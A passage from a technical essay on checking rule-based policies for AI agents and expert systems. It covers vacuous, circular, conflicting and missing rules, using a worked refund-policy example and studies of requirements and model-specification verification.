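In other words, removing part of φ would not change what the set as a whole requires. For instance, under one requirement, if a driver presses a button for more than 5 seconds, an assistance function must not then stay off for more than 10 seconds. Under another, nobody ever presses the button for more than 3 seconds. The two are consistent, because a system in which every press lasts 3 seconds or less meets both. But the rule about the assistance function never applies, and a check for consistency alone would miss this mistake.

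Post and colleagues tried the method on more than 200 requirements that people had already reviewed, covering ten software components at Bosch, the car-parts maker. Eight components had no vacuity and one was too large to check. In the last, which had 81 requirements, the program found that a rule for when the accelerator position is 0 and the driver is braking could never apply. Another requirement gave the accelerator's range as "between 0 and 100", and the formal version had excluded the endpoints, so the position could never be 0. More than 60 other requirements separated the two, which Post and colleagues think is too many for a reviewer to keep in mind. Finding and correcting the error took about half an hour.

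The person who formalised the range misread an ambiguous phrase, so the formal requirement did not match the intended meaning. The checker found this fidelity error only because another requirement depended on the excluded value.

### How a solver tests for these faults

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that translates Cedar rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. It looks for permits that have no effect and for kinds of request that the gate always denies. Let P be the condition of the permit under test, Q that of another permit, F that of a forbid rule, and C the constraints on valid requests. The tool reports a fault when the matching formula has no solution:

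| Fault | Formula with no solution |
|---|---|
| The permit's conditions are impossible | C ∧ P |
| Another permit already covers it | C ∧ P ∧ ¬Q |
| A forbid rule always overrides it | C ∧ P ∧ ¬F |
| The gate denies every request of one kind | C ∧ (P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) |

To compare R6 with R2, the solver looks for a request that satisfies

return requested ∧ damaged ∧ amount < 200 ∧ ¬(return requested ∧ amount < 200)

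No such request exists, so R6 is redundant. If one existed, the solver could return it as a witness, and a person could judge whether the gate should allow it.

A solver can detect more than the early checkers, which compared symbols. For example, it can work out that every amount under 150 is also under 200, even if no one has declared it. But the second formula in the table still compares permits one pair at a time. Suppose one permit covers damaged items under $200, another covers undamaged items under $200, and a third covers returned items under $200. The first two together make the third redundant, though neither does so alone. The solver can find this only if Q is replaced with "at least one of the other permits applies".

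Some drafting systems already run these checks. AWS applies Cedar Analysis to machine-drafted policies after they pass the check on names and syntax. Mondl and colleagues' checker also flags vacuous rules, and returns errors to the drafting model for up to three further attempts. But a model can satisfy such a checker without fixing the real mistake, so someone still has to compare the repaired rule with the policy. For example, changing "gyro on" to "gyro off" would also have made the NASA rule possible, but the attitude hold would then have broken the rule by not working while it was off.

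### Loops

Many circular dependencies are harmless. Preece and colleagues give the example of two rules, one stating that anyone with a degree is a graduate and the other that any graduate has a degree. An engine can detect that it has returned to a question it is already working on and stop. The rules are still useful as long as the user can supply either fact. If neither fact can come from outside the rules, neither rule can ever apply, because each needs the other's conclusion first.

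DISPLAN contained a loop that was harder to spot because it passed through a "not". Applied to a patient's mobility, the rules were:

1. If the additional services include an occupational therapist for mobility, the supporting services include one too.
2. If mobility needs extra support, the additional services include an occupational therapist for mobility.
3. If the patient's carer cannot help with mobility and no service supports it, mobility needs extra support.

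To decide whether a therapist supports the patient's mobility, DISPLAN goes from rule 1 to rule 2 and then to rule 3. Rule 3 requires it to establish that no service supports mobility. The therapist is one of those services, so DISPLAN must again decide whether the therapist supports the patient's mobility.

Stopping the engine would not resolve this loop. Suppose the carer cannot help and there is no other service. If the therapist does not support mobility, the rules imply that she does, but once she does, they no longer justify adding her. The rules make sense as instructions to carry out in order (if nobody is helping yet, add a therapist), but not as statements that are all true at once. An agent policy could contain the same pattern if it required escalating every case that no colleague is handling and also counted escalated cases as being handled by a colleague.

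Some policy languages exclude such loops by design. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog with stratified negation, so the rules must fit into layers and a "not" may refer only to conclusions from a lower layer. Evaluation then always ends and gives a single result. DISPLAN's three rules cannot fit into layers, because the conclusion that rule 3 negates depends on rule 3.

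### The rule that blocks its own release

R1 in the refund draft forbids every tool until the agent has identified the customer. That includes `find_customer`, the only tool that can identify a customer, so the agent can never act. Clause P1 required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything *else*, which allows identification itself, but the draft lost that exception. Yu and colleagues found the same fault in a real draft for an online shop. From a clause about authenticating the user at the start of the conversation, the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookups that perform authentication.

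R1 also makes the draft look safer than it is. The gate never refunds anything, so it passes every test of a prohibition, including the bans on refunding final-sale items and on refunding more than $200 without a manager's approval. A tester also needs to see at least one refund go through.

Comparing R1 with the other rules cannot reveal the problem, since R1 would block the agent even if it were the only rule. A solver that examines single requests can miss it too. In this draft, the solver would report that the gate always denies `find_customer`, but only because no rule permits that tool. If someone added a permit for it, the solver would set "identified" to true and find a request that the gate allows, because it has no information about how "identified" could become true.

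The missing information is what each tool does to the facts. With it, a checker can write down two links that the draft leaves unstated:

- If `find_customer` runs, the agent has identified the customer.
- If the agent has identified the customer, `find_customer` may run.

These form a circular dependency of the kind Preece and Shinghal defined. As with their other loops, an outside input can break this one. If the shop's website has logged the customer in before the conversation starts, R1 doesn't block anything it shouldn't.

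Yu and colleagues supply the information in a table, prepared by a person, that lists which tools can make each predicate true. If a rule restricts a tool that could make the rule's own predicate true, their compiler removes that tool from the rule and leaves the rest in place. If no available tool can make the predicate true, the compiler rejects the rule. For R1, the compiler would free `find_customer` and keep requiring identification for the other three tools. The draft would still need a permit for `find_customer`.

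This check examines one rule at a time, and Yu and colleagues point out that two rules can each pass it and still block each other. Suppose the shop exempts `find_customer` from R1 but adds a rule that forbids calling it until the agent has retrieved an order. R1 still forbids `get_order` until the agent has identified the customer. Both rules pass the check because neither blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition, but the agent needs each tool before it can use the other, so it can use neither.

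A checker could find such a block by working forward from the start of a conversation. It would list the tools that the gate allows at that point, add the facts those tools can establish, see which further tools the gate then allows, and repeat until the list stops growing. With the shop's two rules, the list never includes `find_customer` or `get_order`. This method assumes that every call succeeds and that no later fact triggers a prohibition, so any tool missing from the final list is certain to stay blocked, but a tool on the list may still be unavailable in practice.

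## Conflicting rules

Once the agent has identified the customer, R1 no longer blocks anything, and the other rules in the refund draft apply. Suppose the customer asks for a refund on a damaged lamp bought in a final sale. R5 permits the refund, but R4 forbids it.

The two rules therefore conflict, but researchers use "conflict" and "inconsistency" for several different problems. Some can be found by comparing two rules, others only by also considering what the outside world might do.

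### From a contradictory pair to an unrealizable set

Paschke, in *Verification, Validation and Integrity of Distributed and Interchanged Rule Based Policies*, writes the plainest kind of conflict, a contradictory pair, as follows:

p ∧ q → s
p ∧ q → ¬s

Whenever p and q hold, the two rules give opposite answers. Preece and Shinghal also count a pair as contradictory if one rule has all of the other's conditions plus at least one more. R4 and R5 don't fit even this wider definition, because each has a condition the other lacks ("final sale" and "damaged"). A checker finds their conflict only if it tests whether both rules could apply to the same item.

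A contradiction can also depend on a chain of rules. Suppose the shop adds two rules about clearance goods:

clearance → final sale
clearance ∧ bought within 14 days → permit `refund`

These two don't contradict each other. But R4 forbids refunds on final-sale items, so a clearance item bought three days ago is both refundable and, because it counts as final sale, not refundable.

In both these kinds of conflict, the rules still work for most customers. A set of requirements is unsatisfiable if no behaviour could meet all of them in any situation, as with "send the manager a message every day" and "never send anyone a message". A solver can test for this with one query. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic, then used a solver to check whether any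 state of the machine satisfied them all. The requirements passed, but if they had failed, the solver would have returned an "unsat core", a subset of the requirements that conflict among themselves.

That test is easy to pass, though. Even P4 and P5 pass it, because neither applies to an undamaged item sold at full price.

It is harder to show that a system can meet its requirements whatever happens. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) gives the example of a component that receives a whole number and must output a whole number exactly half as large. The requirement is satisfiable, since an input of 2 gives 1, but an input of 3 has no correct output. Engineers call such a specification unrealizable. For a single step, the definitions differ in one symbol:

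satisfiable: ∃ input ∃ output such that the requirements hold
realizable: ∀ allowed input ∃ output such that the requirements hold

Over a longer run, the system must also choose each output without knowing what the environment will do next. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) therefore calls a specification realizable if the system has a winning strategy, a way of choosing its moves that satisfies the specification however the environment behaves. A counter-strategy is a strategy by which the environment can always force a violation. In an example from *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019), an arbiter must answer requests for a shared resource but may grant access only while an outside signal is on, so the environment's counter-strategy is to leave the signal off.

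P4 and P5 are unrealizable too. The shop can obey both as long as nobody presents a damaged final-sale item, but it can't control whether a customer does. Every unsatisfiable set is unrealizable, but the reverse is false, since P4 and P5 are satisfiable together.

The flight-control requirements contained a real mistake of this kind. One requirement set the gain on an actuator's signal to 0 if the actuator command was marked as failed. Another set it to 1 if the computer's data link had failed. The engineers who wrote the requirements missed the conflict, and so did those who formalised them. A realizability check returned the case in which both failures happen at once.

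Realizability checks can find missing assumptions as well as contradictions. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) formalises 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. Most of the problems the checker reported came from missing assumptions about the robot's starting state, but it also found a real conflict. One requirement had the robot confirm a command immediately if the command was ambiguous or risky, while two others had it gather information through more than one channel before confirming if speech was incomplete or the room was noisy. An ambiguous command in a noisy room triggers both instructions. The paper proposes a rewording but doesn't report whether it removed the conflict. The checker ran on each category of requirements separately and timed out on some groups, so other conflicts may remain.

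The difference between satisfying and realizing a requirement also affects how to read a solver's other reports. One of the dialysis requirements applies when venous pressure falls below its lower limit. Another says the pressure must stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. Hall and Eiers' solver treated the second as always true, which meant the first could never apply, so it reported the first as redundant. They advise an engineer to check whether the redundancy was intended. If the pressure can fall for reasons outside the machine's control, such as a needle slipping out, the second requirement is unrealizable and the first protects the patient.

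### Clashes that depend on a declaration

"Permit" and "forbid" are opposites in any policy language, so a checker needs no help to see that they clash. Other conclusions are incompatible only because of facts about the subject. DISPLAN, the care-planning program, had a rule that a homeless patient will not be going home. Another rule said that if a patient is homeless, every category of home assessment is irrelevant. By default, "going home" was itself one of those categories. The rules therefore gave two values for a homeless patient:

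homeless → going home = no
homeless ∧ "going home" is a home-assessment category → going home = irrelevant

Preece and Shinghal's checker, COVER, reported a conflict because "going home" could hold only one value. A person might accept both "no" and "irrelevant", since someone without a home won't be going there. Without the one-value constraint, a program that compares symbols would treat the two answers as merely different words. The clash is hard to see in the rules as written because the second rule uses the general term "category", which the checker had to replace with "going home".

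Two prohibitions in a gate's rules can also conflict. Suppose the `refund` tool took a payment method as an argument. One rule forbids refunding a damaged item except to the original card, and another forbids refunding an order older than 90 days except as store credit. Each call can name only one method, so the gate will refuse every refund of a damaged item from an order older than 90 days. A search for conflicts between permissions and prohibitions would miss this, because both rules are prohibitions.

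A declared constraint may also fail when the system runs. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that conflict detection is solved when every condition is strictly true or false, but that many systems now act on scores from classifiers. A policy writer may intend two categories to be disjoint, yet one query can score above the threshold for both, and the compiler gives no warning. A shop could have this problem if it used separate classifiers to detect damage by the courier and damage by the customer, because the same photograph might satisfy both.

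### Sixteen overlaps in the refund draft

The refund draft is small enough to check completely. With the customer identified, four facts can each be true or false: return requested, damaged, final sale and manager approved. The amount can be under, at or over $200. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 cases. R4, the only prohibition left, applies to the 24 cases with a final sale:

| Final-sale item | Cases | Rules that permit the refund |
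|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 12 | R5 in every case, sometimes with R2, R3 or R6 |
| Undamaged, return requested, under $200 | 2 | R2 |
| Undamaged, over $200, manager approved | 2 | R3 |
| Any other undamaged item | 8 | None |

A permission and the prohibition both apply in 16 cases. In four of them, the item is undamaged, and the overlap is an ordinary exception. Under P2, small refunds "may" be issued, and P4 excludes final-sale items from that general permission. Policies are normally written this way, and nobody at the shop would be surprised by the result.

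The other 12 cases differ because P5 says damaged items are "always" refunded and P4 says final-sale items are "never" refunded. Each clause is worded as if it had no exceptions, so the text gives no reason to treat one as an exception to the other.

The draft understates this clash. A gate can allow or block a refund but can't make the agent issue one, so the model turned the duty in P5 into a permission in R5. An agent that never refunds anything breaks P5 but complies with R5. As a result, each of the 16 overlaps in the draft is a permit and a forbid that apply to the same request.

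### What "forbid overrides permit" decides

In Cedar, a forbid rule overrides any permit rule, so the gate blocks the refund in all 16 cases. When money is at stake, wrongly blocking a request is often safer than wrongly allowing it. This resolves the conflict in the narrow sense that every request gets exactly one answer.

But the rule of precedence also means that customers with damaged final-sale items don't get their money back, which nobody at the shop decided. This happens because of how Cedar combines rules and because the model wrote P4 as a prohibition. The solver checks on permits described earlier don't catch it, because they only detect permits that a forbid rule *always* overrides, and R5 still applies to damaged items sold at full price.

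Neither order of precedence lets a shop refund only the damaged items. If permits overrode forbids, the gate would refund the 12 damaged items, but also the four undamaged ones that P4 was meant to exclude. Adding another permit to the Cedar draft would have no effect, because R4 would override it too. To refund only the damaged items, the shop has to narrow R4 to "final sale and not damaged: forbid `refund`". If it prefers to refuse refunds for damaged final-sale items, it can add "not final sale" to R5. This wouldn't change the gate's verdicts, but the rules would then record a deliberate decision.

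The flight-control engineers also ended up with an order of precedence, under which a failed command sets the gain to 0 even if the data link has failed too. But they asked the experts who had written the requirements about this case, and the experts chose which of the two rules takes precedence.

A policy language can require such a choice. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes warehouse robots whose operators give instructions in English. A language model turns these instructions into structured policies, in which rules for special events, such as a fire alarm, carry priorities. If two conflicting rules have equal priority, the program rejects the whole policy and the robot keeps its previous mission. But a checker that rejected every overlap in a refund policy would also reject the four ordinary exceptions.

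One way to tell them apart is to record how strongly each clause was worded. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) does this for system prompts, the standing instructions that govern an agent. Mason divided the 1,490-line prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into 56 blocks and labelled each by topic and as a mandate, a prohibition, guidance or information. A mandate and a prohibition on the same topic are a possible contradiction. Four of the 21 problems found this way were contradictions about a to-do list tool. The general instructions required the agent to always use it, while the instructions for committing code prohibited its use. The narrower instruction could be read as an exception, but the model has to infer that. Mason estimates that a program without a language model could have detected 20 of the 21 problems, although this depends on labels that Mason assigned by hand. Under the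 same scheme, P5 is a mandate and P4 a prohibition, so the checker would report them, while P2 is only a permission and would pass.

### Conflicts in model specifications

AI companies publish long documents, called model specifications, that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training and evaluation. The rules are written in ordinary language and cover open-ended conversations, so a solver cannot check them until someone translates them into a formal language.

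One way to look for conflicts is to compare how models respond to the same requests. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice. They put the requests to twelve models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. The models' answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

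They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. The judges were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five models tested. The majority of judges found fault with all five answers for 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and for 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with each other. If five quite different answers all break the specification, it may be impossible to comply. For example, when a request for risky information might have a legitimate research purpose, refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions, and answering breaks the safety rules.

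This evidence is indirect. The judges agreed only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and models may differ because of their training. The method also misses any conflict that all the models resolve the same way.

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examine the text instead. Their system, VERISPEC, leaves the rules in English because formal languages tend to lose distinctions such as those between "may", "should" and "must". It first splits the OpenAI Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a precondition (when it applies), a postcondition (what the model must then do) and an authority level. It also attaches to each rule any examples and exceptions from elsewhere in the document that affect the rule's meaning.

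Checking every pair of rules would take 81,810 comparisons, most of them between unrelated rules. VERISPEC therefore sorts the rules by topic and authority level into 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. It doesn't compare rules from different levels, because the higher level already takes precedence under the Model Spec.

Claude Opus 5 then reads each group five times. To report a conflict, it must describe a situation in which both rules apply, argue that no response could satisfy both, and explain why the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict. This is the single-step test for unrealizability, except that it relies on a language model's argument instead of a solver's proof.

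In one witness, a user supplies code with a syntax error and asks the model to add explanatory comments and return only the code. The model has one rule against making changes the user didn't ask for and another that code should run. The model can't obey both, and it isn't allowed to point out the error separately.

Xie and colleagues compared VERISPEC with simpler methods that used the same model. Two reviewers checked every report:

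| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, coding agent | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Whole document, one prompt | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| Rules grouped by section of the document | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| VERISPEC's groups, no witness required | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| VERISPEC | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

Requiring a witness made the largest difference. Without this requirement, the model reported 221 conflicts, and most of the false ones were apparent tensions resolved by an exception or example elsewhere in the document. Grouping by topic also mattered, since the methods that went section by section found only the one conflict whose two rules were in the same section.

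Eight of VERISPEC's 13 reports were wrong, and some of the five confirmed conflicts are open to argument. In one, a parent who has put a child at risk asks to be told that she isn't a bad mother. One rule says the model "may" be polite to avoid worsening someone's self-image, and another forbids flattery. A model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule, so this case resembles the four ordinary exceptions in the refund draft more than the 12 real clashes. Another conflict involves the rule about working code, which says only that code should "typically" run. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began internal discussions. Nobody knows how many conflicts VERISPEC missed, because there is no complete list to check its reports against.

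### Language models and solvers as conflict detectors

A study of police policy gives some idea of how many conflicts a language model misses. In *Policy Central*, Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) tested models on 302 pairs of passages, 26 of them conflicting, from one department's documents. Their more thorough system recognised 23 of the 26 conflicts when it was given the right two passages, and 16 when it had to find the pairs itself. These figures are approximate because many of the labels came from other models, and people checked only the disputed ones.

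Their cheaper system does worse because it first retrieves passages with similar wording, and conflicting rules need not resemble each other. One rule barred narcotics officers from wearing uniform off duty, and another required officers to wear it on extra-duty jobs. Neither was among the 20 passages most similar to the other. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool released by IBM that also relies on topic similarity to find content that one policy allows and another forbids, so the tool may have the same weakness. Baracaldo and colleagues tell users to have experts check its output.

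Counting reports is a poor way to compare detectors. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), an older rule-based tool reported five contradictions in ten privacy policies, while language models reported an average of 31.25 per combination of model and prompt. The models may have caught more real contradictions, but VERISPEC's 221 unfiltered reports show that many of the extra reports could be false.

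A solver is much more reliable for rules that are already formal. It covers all 48 refund cases in one query, and if it finds no overlap, there is none in the rules as written. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) describes SAT-LLM, which combines a language model with a solver to find conflicting requirements. Every conflict it reported was real, and it found 83% of those present, outperforming ChatGPT alone.

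The solver's weakness is that it checks only the translation. Chae and colleagues gave four small language models 100 contradictory instructions for the warehouse robots. Each model recognised between 45 and 100 of them as contradictory during translation, and the formal checks that followed raised the total rejected to between 96 and 100. A contradiction can get past those checks if the model drops one of the clashing clauses, because what remains is consistent.

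It therefore makes sense to check the original policy with a language model and the draft with a solver, and to require a witness from both. If the model finds a conflict in the policy that the solver can't find in the draft, the translation may have removed it by leaving something out. If both find it, the witness can be turned into a question that the policy's author can answer without knowing logic, such as "If a customer bought a lamp in a final sale and it is damaged, does the shop refund it?"

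## Missing rules

Suppose a customer returns an undamaged jacket that cost exactly $200 and was not a final-sale item. R2 permits refunds under $200, and R3 permits refunds over $200 if a manager approves. No rule in the draft applies to the jacket, although P2 allows refunds "up to $200".

A reader can easily overlook a missing rule because there is no faulty text to notice. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, searched the standards for 5G mobile networks for missing instructions. They point out that no keyword or malformed sentence marks a gap, so a reader can find it only by thinking of the situation it concerns. Language models have the same difficulty. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, and models detected wrongly included items six to seven times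 as often as missing ones.

### Gaps, unused inputs and under-specification

In Preece and Shinghal's notation, the rules R have a gap if, for some environment E,

{G : infer(G, R, E)} = ∅

where G ranges over the goals. The jacket is such a case, since the rules yield neither "permit" nor "forbid". Suwa and colleagues had used a narrower definition, in which a rule is missing only if the situation requires a conclusion and no rule supplies it. A program can test for the first kind of gap, but whether a situation requires a conclusion depends on what the system is for.

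An unused input is a fact declared as an input that is neither a goal nor a condition of any rule. *Consistency and Completeness of a Knowledge Base* (van Soest, 1986) applies the same test to individual values. If no rule mentions a declared value, someone should either write a rule for it or delete it. If the shop had declared three amounts (under, at and over $200), this quick test would report "exactly $200" without checking any combinations. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a current version of this test, which reports "personal leave" if a policy lists it as a type of leave but has no rule about it.

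A specification is under-specified for a case if it allows two different behaviours in that case. Dang and colleagues found an example in the standard for the internet's name servers, which requires an update to raise a serial number but does not fix by how much. After one update containing three changes, two server programs raised the number by one and another raised it by three, and all three programs complied with the standard.

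A missing rule often has the same effect as loose wording, because any behaviour in the uncovered case complies with the specification. In 5G, the network can command a base station to close some of a phone's data sessions. The standard has no rule for a command that includes a session that is no longer active. One implementation skips that session and closes the others, while another rejects the command and disconnects the phone. Dang and colleagues separate missing rules from loose wording because fixing the first means adding a rule, while fixing the second means making an existing rule more precise.

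### Gaps left on purpose

Some gaps are deliberate. A fault-diagnosis program needs no rule for working equipment, and Preece and Shinghal found that many reported gaps were "do nothing" cases of this kind. Under-specification can also be deliberate. Because refunds "may" be issued under P2, an agent complies whether or not it pays, and the shop may want that discretion.

When a standard deliberately leaves a choice open, language models often mistake this for an omission. Dang and colleagues gave two frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, whole 5G standards and let them choose how to search for problems. Of the 530 problems the models reported, 46% were genuine and 35% were choices left open on purpose. One report quoted the clause that leaves the decision to the network operator.

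The models did better with narrower questions. Dang and colleagues' own system, SpecLens, asks a model about one step at a time: which message arrives, what state the receiver is in, and what should happen next. Either two experts or a comparison of two implementations' code supported 94% of its 197 proposals. The comparison with broader questions is rough, since SpecLens used a smaller model and different people judged the results.

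### How the ONCOCIN checker worked

Suwa and colleagues' checker made gaps visible by writing out every case. It worked in five steps:

1. Group the rules that set the same parameter in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one course of chemotherapy.
2. List the conditions that those rules use and the values they mention, with "other" standing for all remaining numbers.
3. Make a table with a row for every combination of values.
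4. Enter what each rule concludes, then mark the rows where rules conflict, where they repeat each other, and where there is no rule.
5. For each empty row, propose a rule with those conditions and a blank conclusion.

Their example concerns the dose of cytoxan, a cancer drug, in a combination called CVP. Someone had just added one rule and deleted another. As van Soest notes, deleting a rule can't create a conflict, but it can open a gap. The rules used three conditions, each with two values, so the table had eight combinations:

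| | Blood counts allow full dose | First cycle of treatment | First cycle since radiation | Rules that apply | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 | |
| C2 | No | Yes | Yes | 67 and 667 | Redundant |
| C3 | Yes | Yes | No | Default only | |
| C4 | No | Yes | No | None | Missing |
| C5 | Yes | No | Yes | 82 | |
| C6 | No | No | Yes | 69 and 600 | Conflict |
| C7 | Yes | No | No | Default only | |
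| C8 | No | No | No | None | Missing |

The default, rule 76, raises the previous dose by 50 mg per square metre of body surface whenever the blood counts are good. It also matches C1 and C5, but ONCOCIN tries defaults only after the normal rules have failed, so the checker did not report a conflict there. In C6, rule 69 lowers the dose because the blood counts are poor, but rule 600 gives the same dose that rule 82 gives to patients with good counts.

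Both empty rows concern patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose and who have not just had radiation. For C4, the checker generated a rule with all three conditions that ended "Conclude that the current attenuated dose is...". The checker could detect that a dose was missing, but only the cancer specialist could supply the number.

Suwa and colleagues ran the checker regularly while they built ONCOCIN. They report that it suggested rules the specialist had overlooked, but give no counts. The conflicts and redundancies it found usually came from a rule assigned to the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table.

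The checker also exposed badly chosen concepts. It once proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no sense. In discussing why, the team realised that several yes/no parameters were different values of a single parameter. The refund draft has the same weakness if "under 200" and "over 200" are separate yes/no facts. The draft then allows both to be true, which is impossible, and it is easy to forget that both are false at exactly $200. Using a single amount with three ranges removes the impossible combination and gives exactly $200 its own row.

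Both specialists and engineers found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that tables could help language models too. They gave models short lists of words and simple criteria, such as containing a double letter. The largest model tested, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.77 out of 1 when it judged words one at a time, but 0.48 when it listed all the qualifying words. The gap disappeared on this task when a newer model, GPT-5.1, reasoned before answering. For a policy, a program can generate the table's rows, and a model or a person can judge each one.

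### COVER's search for missing rules

A full table doubles in size with each added yes/no condition, so 20 conditions give more than a million rows. Preece and Shinghal's checker, COVER, also had to handle chains of rules. It generated combinations of inputs, tested whether the rules covered each one, and reported the uncovered ones.

Users could limit the search to keep it manageable. COVER could also combine only "relevant" inputs, those that already appeared together in a rule or a chain of rules. In the refund draft, it would combine return, damage and amount (12 cases), and amount with manager approval (6 cases). The search would cover 18 combinations instead of 48 and still find the jacket case. But it would miss any gap that depends on two facts not already connected by a rule or chain of rules, and people often leave gaps by forgetting that two facts affect each other.

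At Bell Canada, COVER raised a false alarm about a missing rule for a case in which no fuse had blown, the answer about replacing the fuse was "yes", and the answer about voltages was "no". The case could not occur because the system asked its questions in order, and a technician who had found no blown fuse would never reach the question about replacing it. The designer could see this at once, but COVER had no information about the order of the questions. A gate's rules can also cause such false alarms, for example about a manager's approval of a $20 refund, when nobody would send a refund that small to a manager.

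### The eight uncovered refunds

Of the 48 refund cases, R4 forbids the 24 with a final-sale item. R5 permits the 12 with a damaged item that was not in a final sale, and R2 and R3 permit four of the others. That leaves eight cases with no rule, all of them undamaged items sold outside a final sale:

| Uncovered case | Number | What the policy implies |
|---|---|---|
| No return requested, under $200 | 2 | Refuse (P2) |
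| No return requested, exactly $200 | 2 | Refuse (P2) |
| Over $200, no manager's approval | 2 | Refuse (P3) |
| Return requested, exactly $200 | 2 | Refund allowed (P2) |

Cedar refuses all eight. Six of the refusals are right, and the shop probably never meant to write rules for those cases. The other two are wrong because the model translated "up to $200" as "under 200". An empty row can therefore reveal a mistranslation even though the checker never reads the policy.

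The mistake is easier to spot because the model translated P3 correctly. If it had also changed "over $200" to "$200 or more", R3 would have permitted the jacket's refund whenever a manager approved. The rules would have failed to cover only the case without approval, and a refusal there could have looked like an ordinary refusal for lack of approval. Other errors leave no gap, such as replacing "the item was returned" with "return requested" in R2.

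Boundary errors are easy to make. In one of AWS's examples, a company's document requires "12+ months" of employment for parental leave, which would normally include someone with exactly 12. The corrected rule requires more than 12 months. AWS's reasoning checks treat rules as logical constraints, so for an employee with exactly 12 months, this rule is compatible with both "eligible" and "not eligible".

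Once the shop has reviewed the eight cases, it can record the six intended refusals with two forbid rules for undamaged items: one for refunds of $200 or less with no return requested, and one for refunds over $200 without approval. Neither rule would change a verdict today, and the next check would report only the two real gaps. However, in Cedar these rules would override any permit added later. The shop can avoid this by recording its answers in the checker instead, as Suwa and colleagues proposed.

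### How defaults hide gaps

A default gives the gate an answer in every case, but it makes gaps harder to see. If a checker counts the default as a rule, the set of conclusions is never empty, so no case meets the definition of a gap. In use, the refusal of the $200 jacket looks the same as the six correct refusals. A checker should therefore look for gaps among the written rules before it applies the default.

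ONCOCIN's checker accepted defaults as answers, so it did not mark C3 as missing a rule. Only rule 76 applies to C3. That rule raises the previous dose, but C3 is a patient's first cycle, when there may be no previous dose.

Another of Suwa and colleagues' tables shows how much can depend on a default. It sets the dose of the drug DTIC for patients with low white blood cell counts. One rule gives 25% of the full dose for counts from 1.5 up to 2.0 (in thousands), another gives 50% for a higher range, and the default is 100%. Neither rule covers counts below 1.5, so by this table alone, the patients with the fewest white cells would get the full dose. The checker reported no problems, though another part of ONCOCIN may have postponed these patients' treatment.

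Whether a gate allows or blocks uncovered requests determines which mistakes a missing rule causes. If the refund gate allowed them, it would get the two $200 refunds right and the other six cases wrong. In NOMOS, which allows uncovered calls, the same choice between allowing and blocking arises for each missing fact. Suppose the shop's system fails to report whether an item was in a final sale. A rule that forbids refunds on final-sale items doesn't apply, because its condition is not known to hold, so the refund goes through. A precondition that the item is known not to have been in a final sale blocks the refund. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

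They also measured what happens when a draft has no rule for a clause. On τ²-bench's online-shop tasks, 40 calls that broke the policy got past the gate. The draft had left out two clauses, one on where a refund may be sent and one on exchanging an item for itself, and 21 of the 40 calls broke one of them. The handwritten rules used to count violations also missed such calls, until an audit with another language model exposed the problem. Correcting the count raised the measured violation rate from 3.3% to 6.9%.

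### Conditions that nobody named

A table can show gaps only among the conditions it includes. ONCOCIN's checker took its columns from the existing rules, so if every rule left out a relevant fact, the table did too. Suppose a drafted leave policy makes all full-time employees eligible for parental leave and has no variable for length of employment. A table of that draft has one column, for full-time status, and no row shows that length of employment is missing.

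In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026), Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal had GPT-4.1 write rules from health-insurance documents and tested them on 814 medical procedures under each of seven plans. In 26.5% of the errors, no rule applied, so a search for gaps could have found the problem. In the other 73.5%, the rules left out a relevant attribute and the wrong rule applied. Pokharel and colleagues think the model often overlooked attributes that came late in a long list.

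TEIRESIAS, an earlier Stanford program, looked for missing conditions directly. It recorded which conditions usually appeared in rules with a given conclusion, and flagged any new rule that lacked one. In the refund draft, R5 is the only permit that doesn't mention an amount, so a similar check could prompt a reviewer to confirm whether the shop wants to refund damaged goods of any value.

Another approach is to compare the draft with the document. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes a program that checks whether each passage stating a requirement is cited by at least one rule, and sends uncovered passages back to the model. This check could catch the two clauses missing from the online shop's draft, but it would not catch the problem with the $200 jacket, because every clause of the refund policy has a rule.

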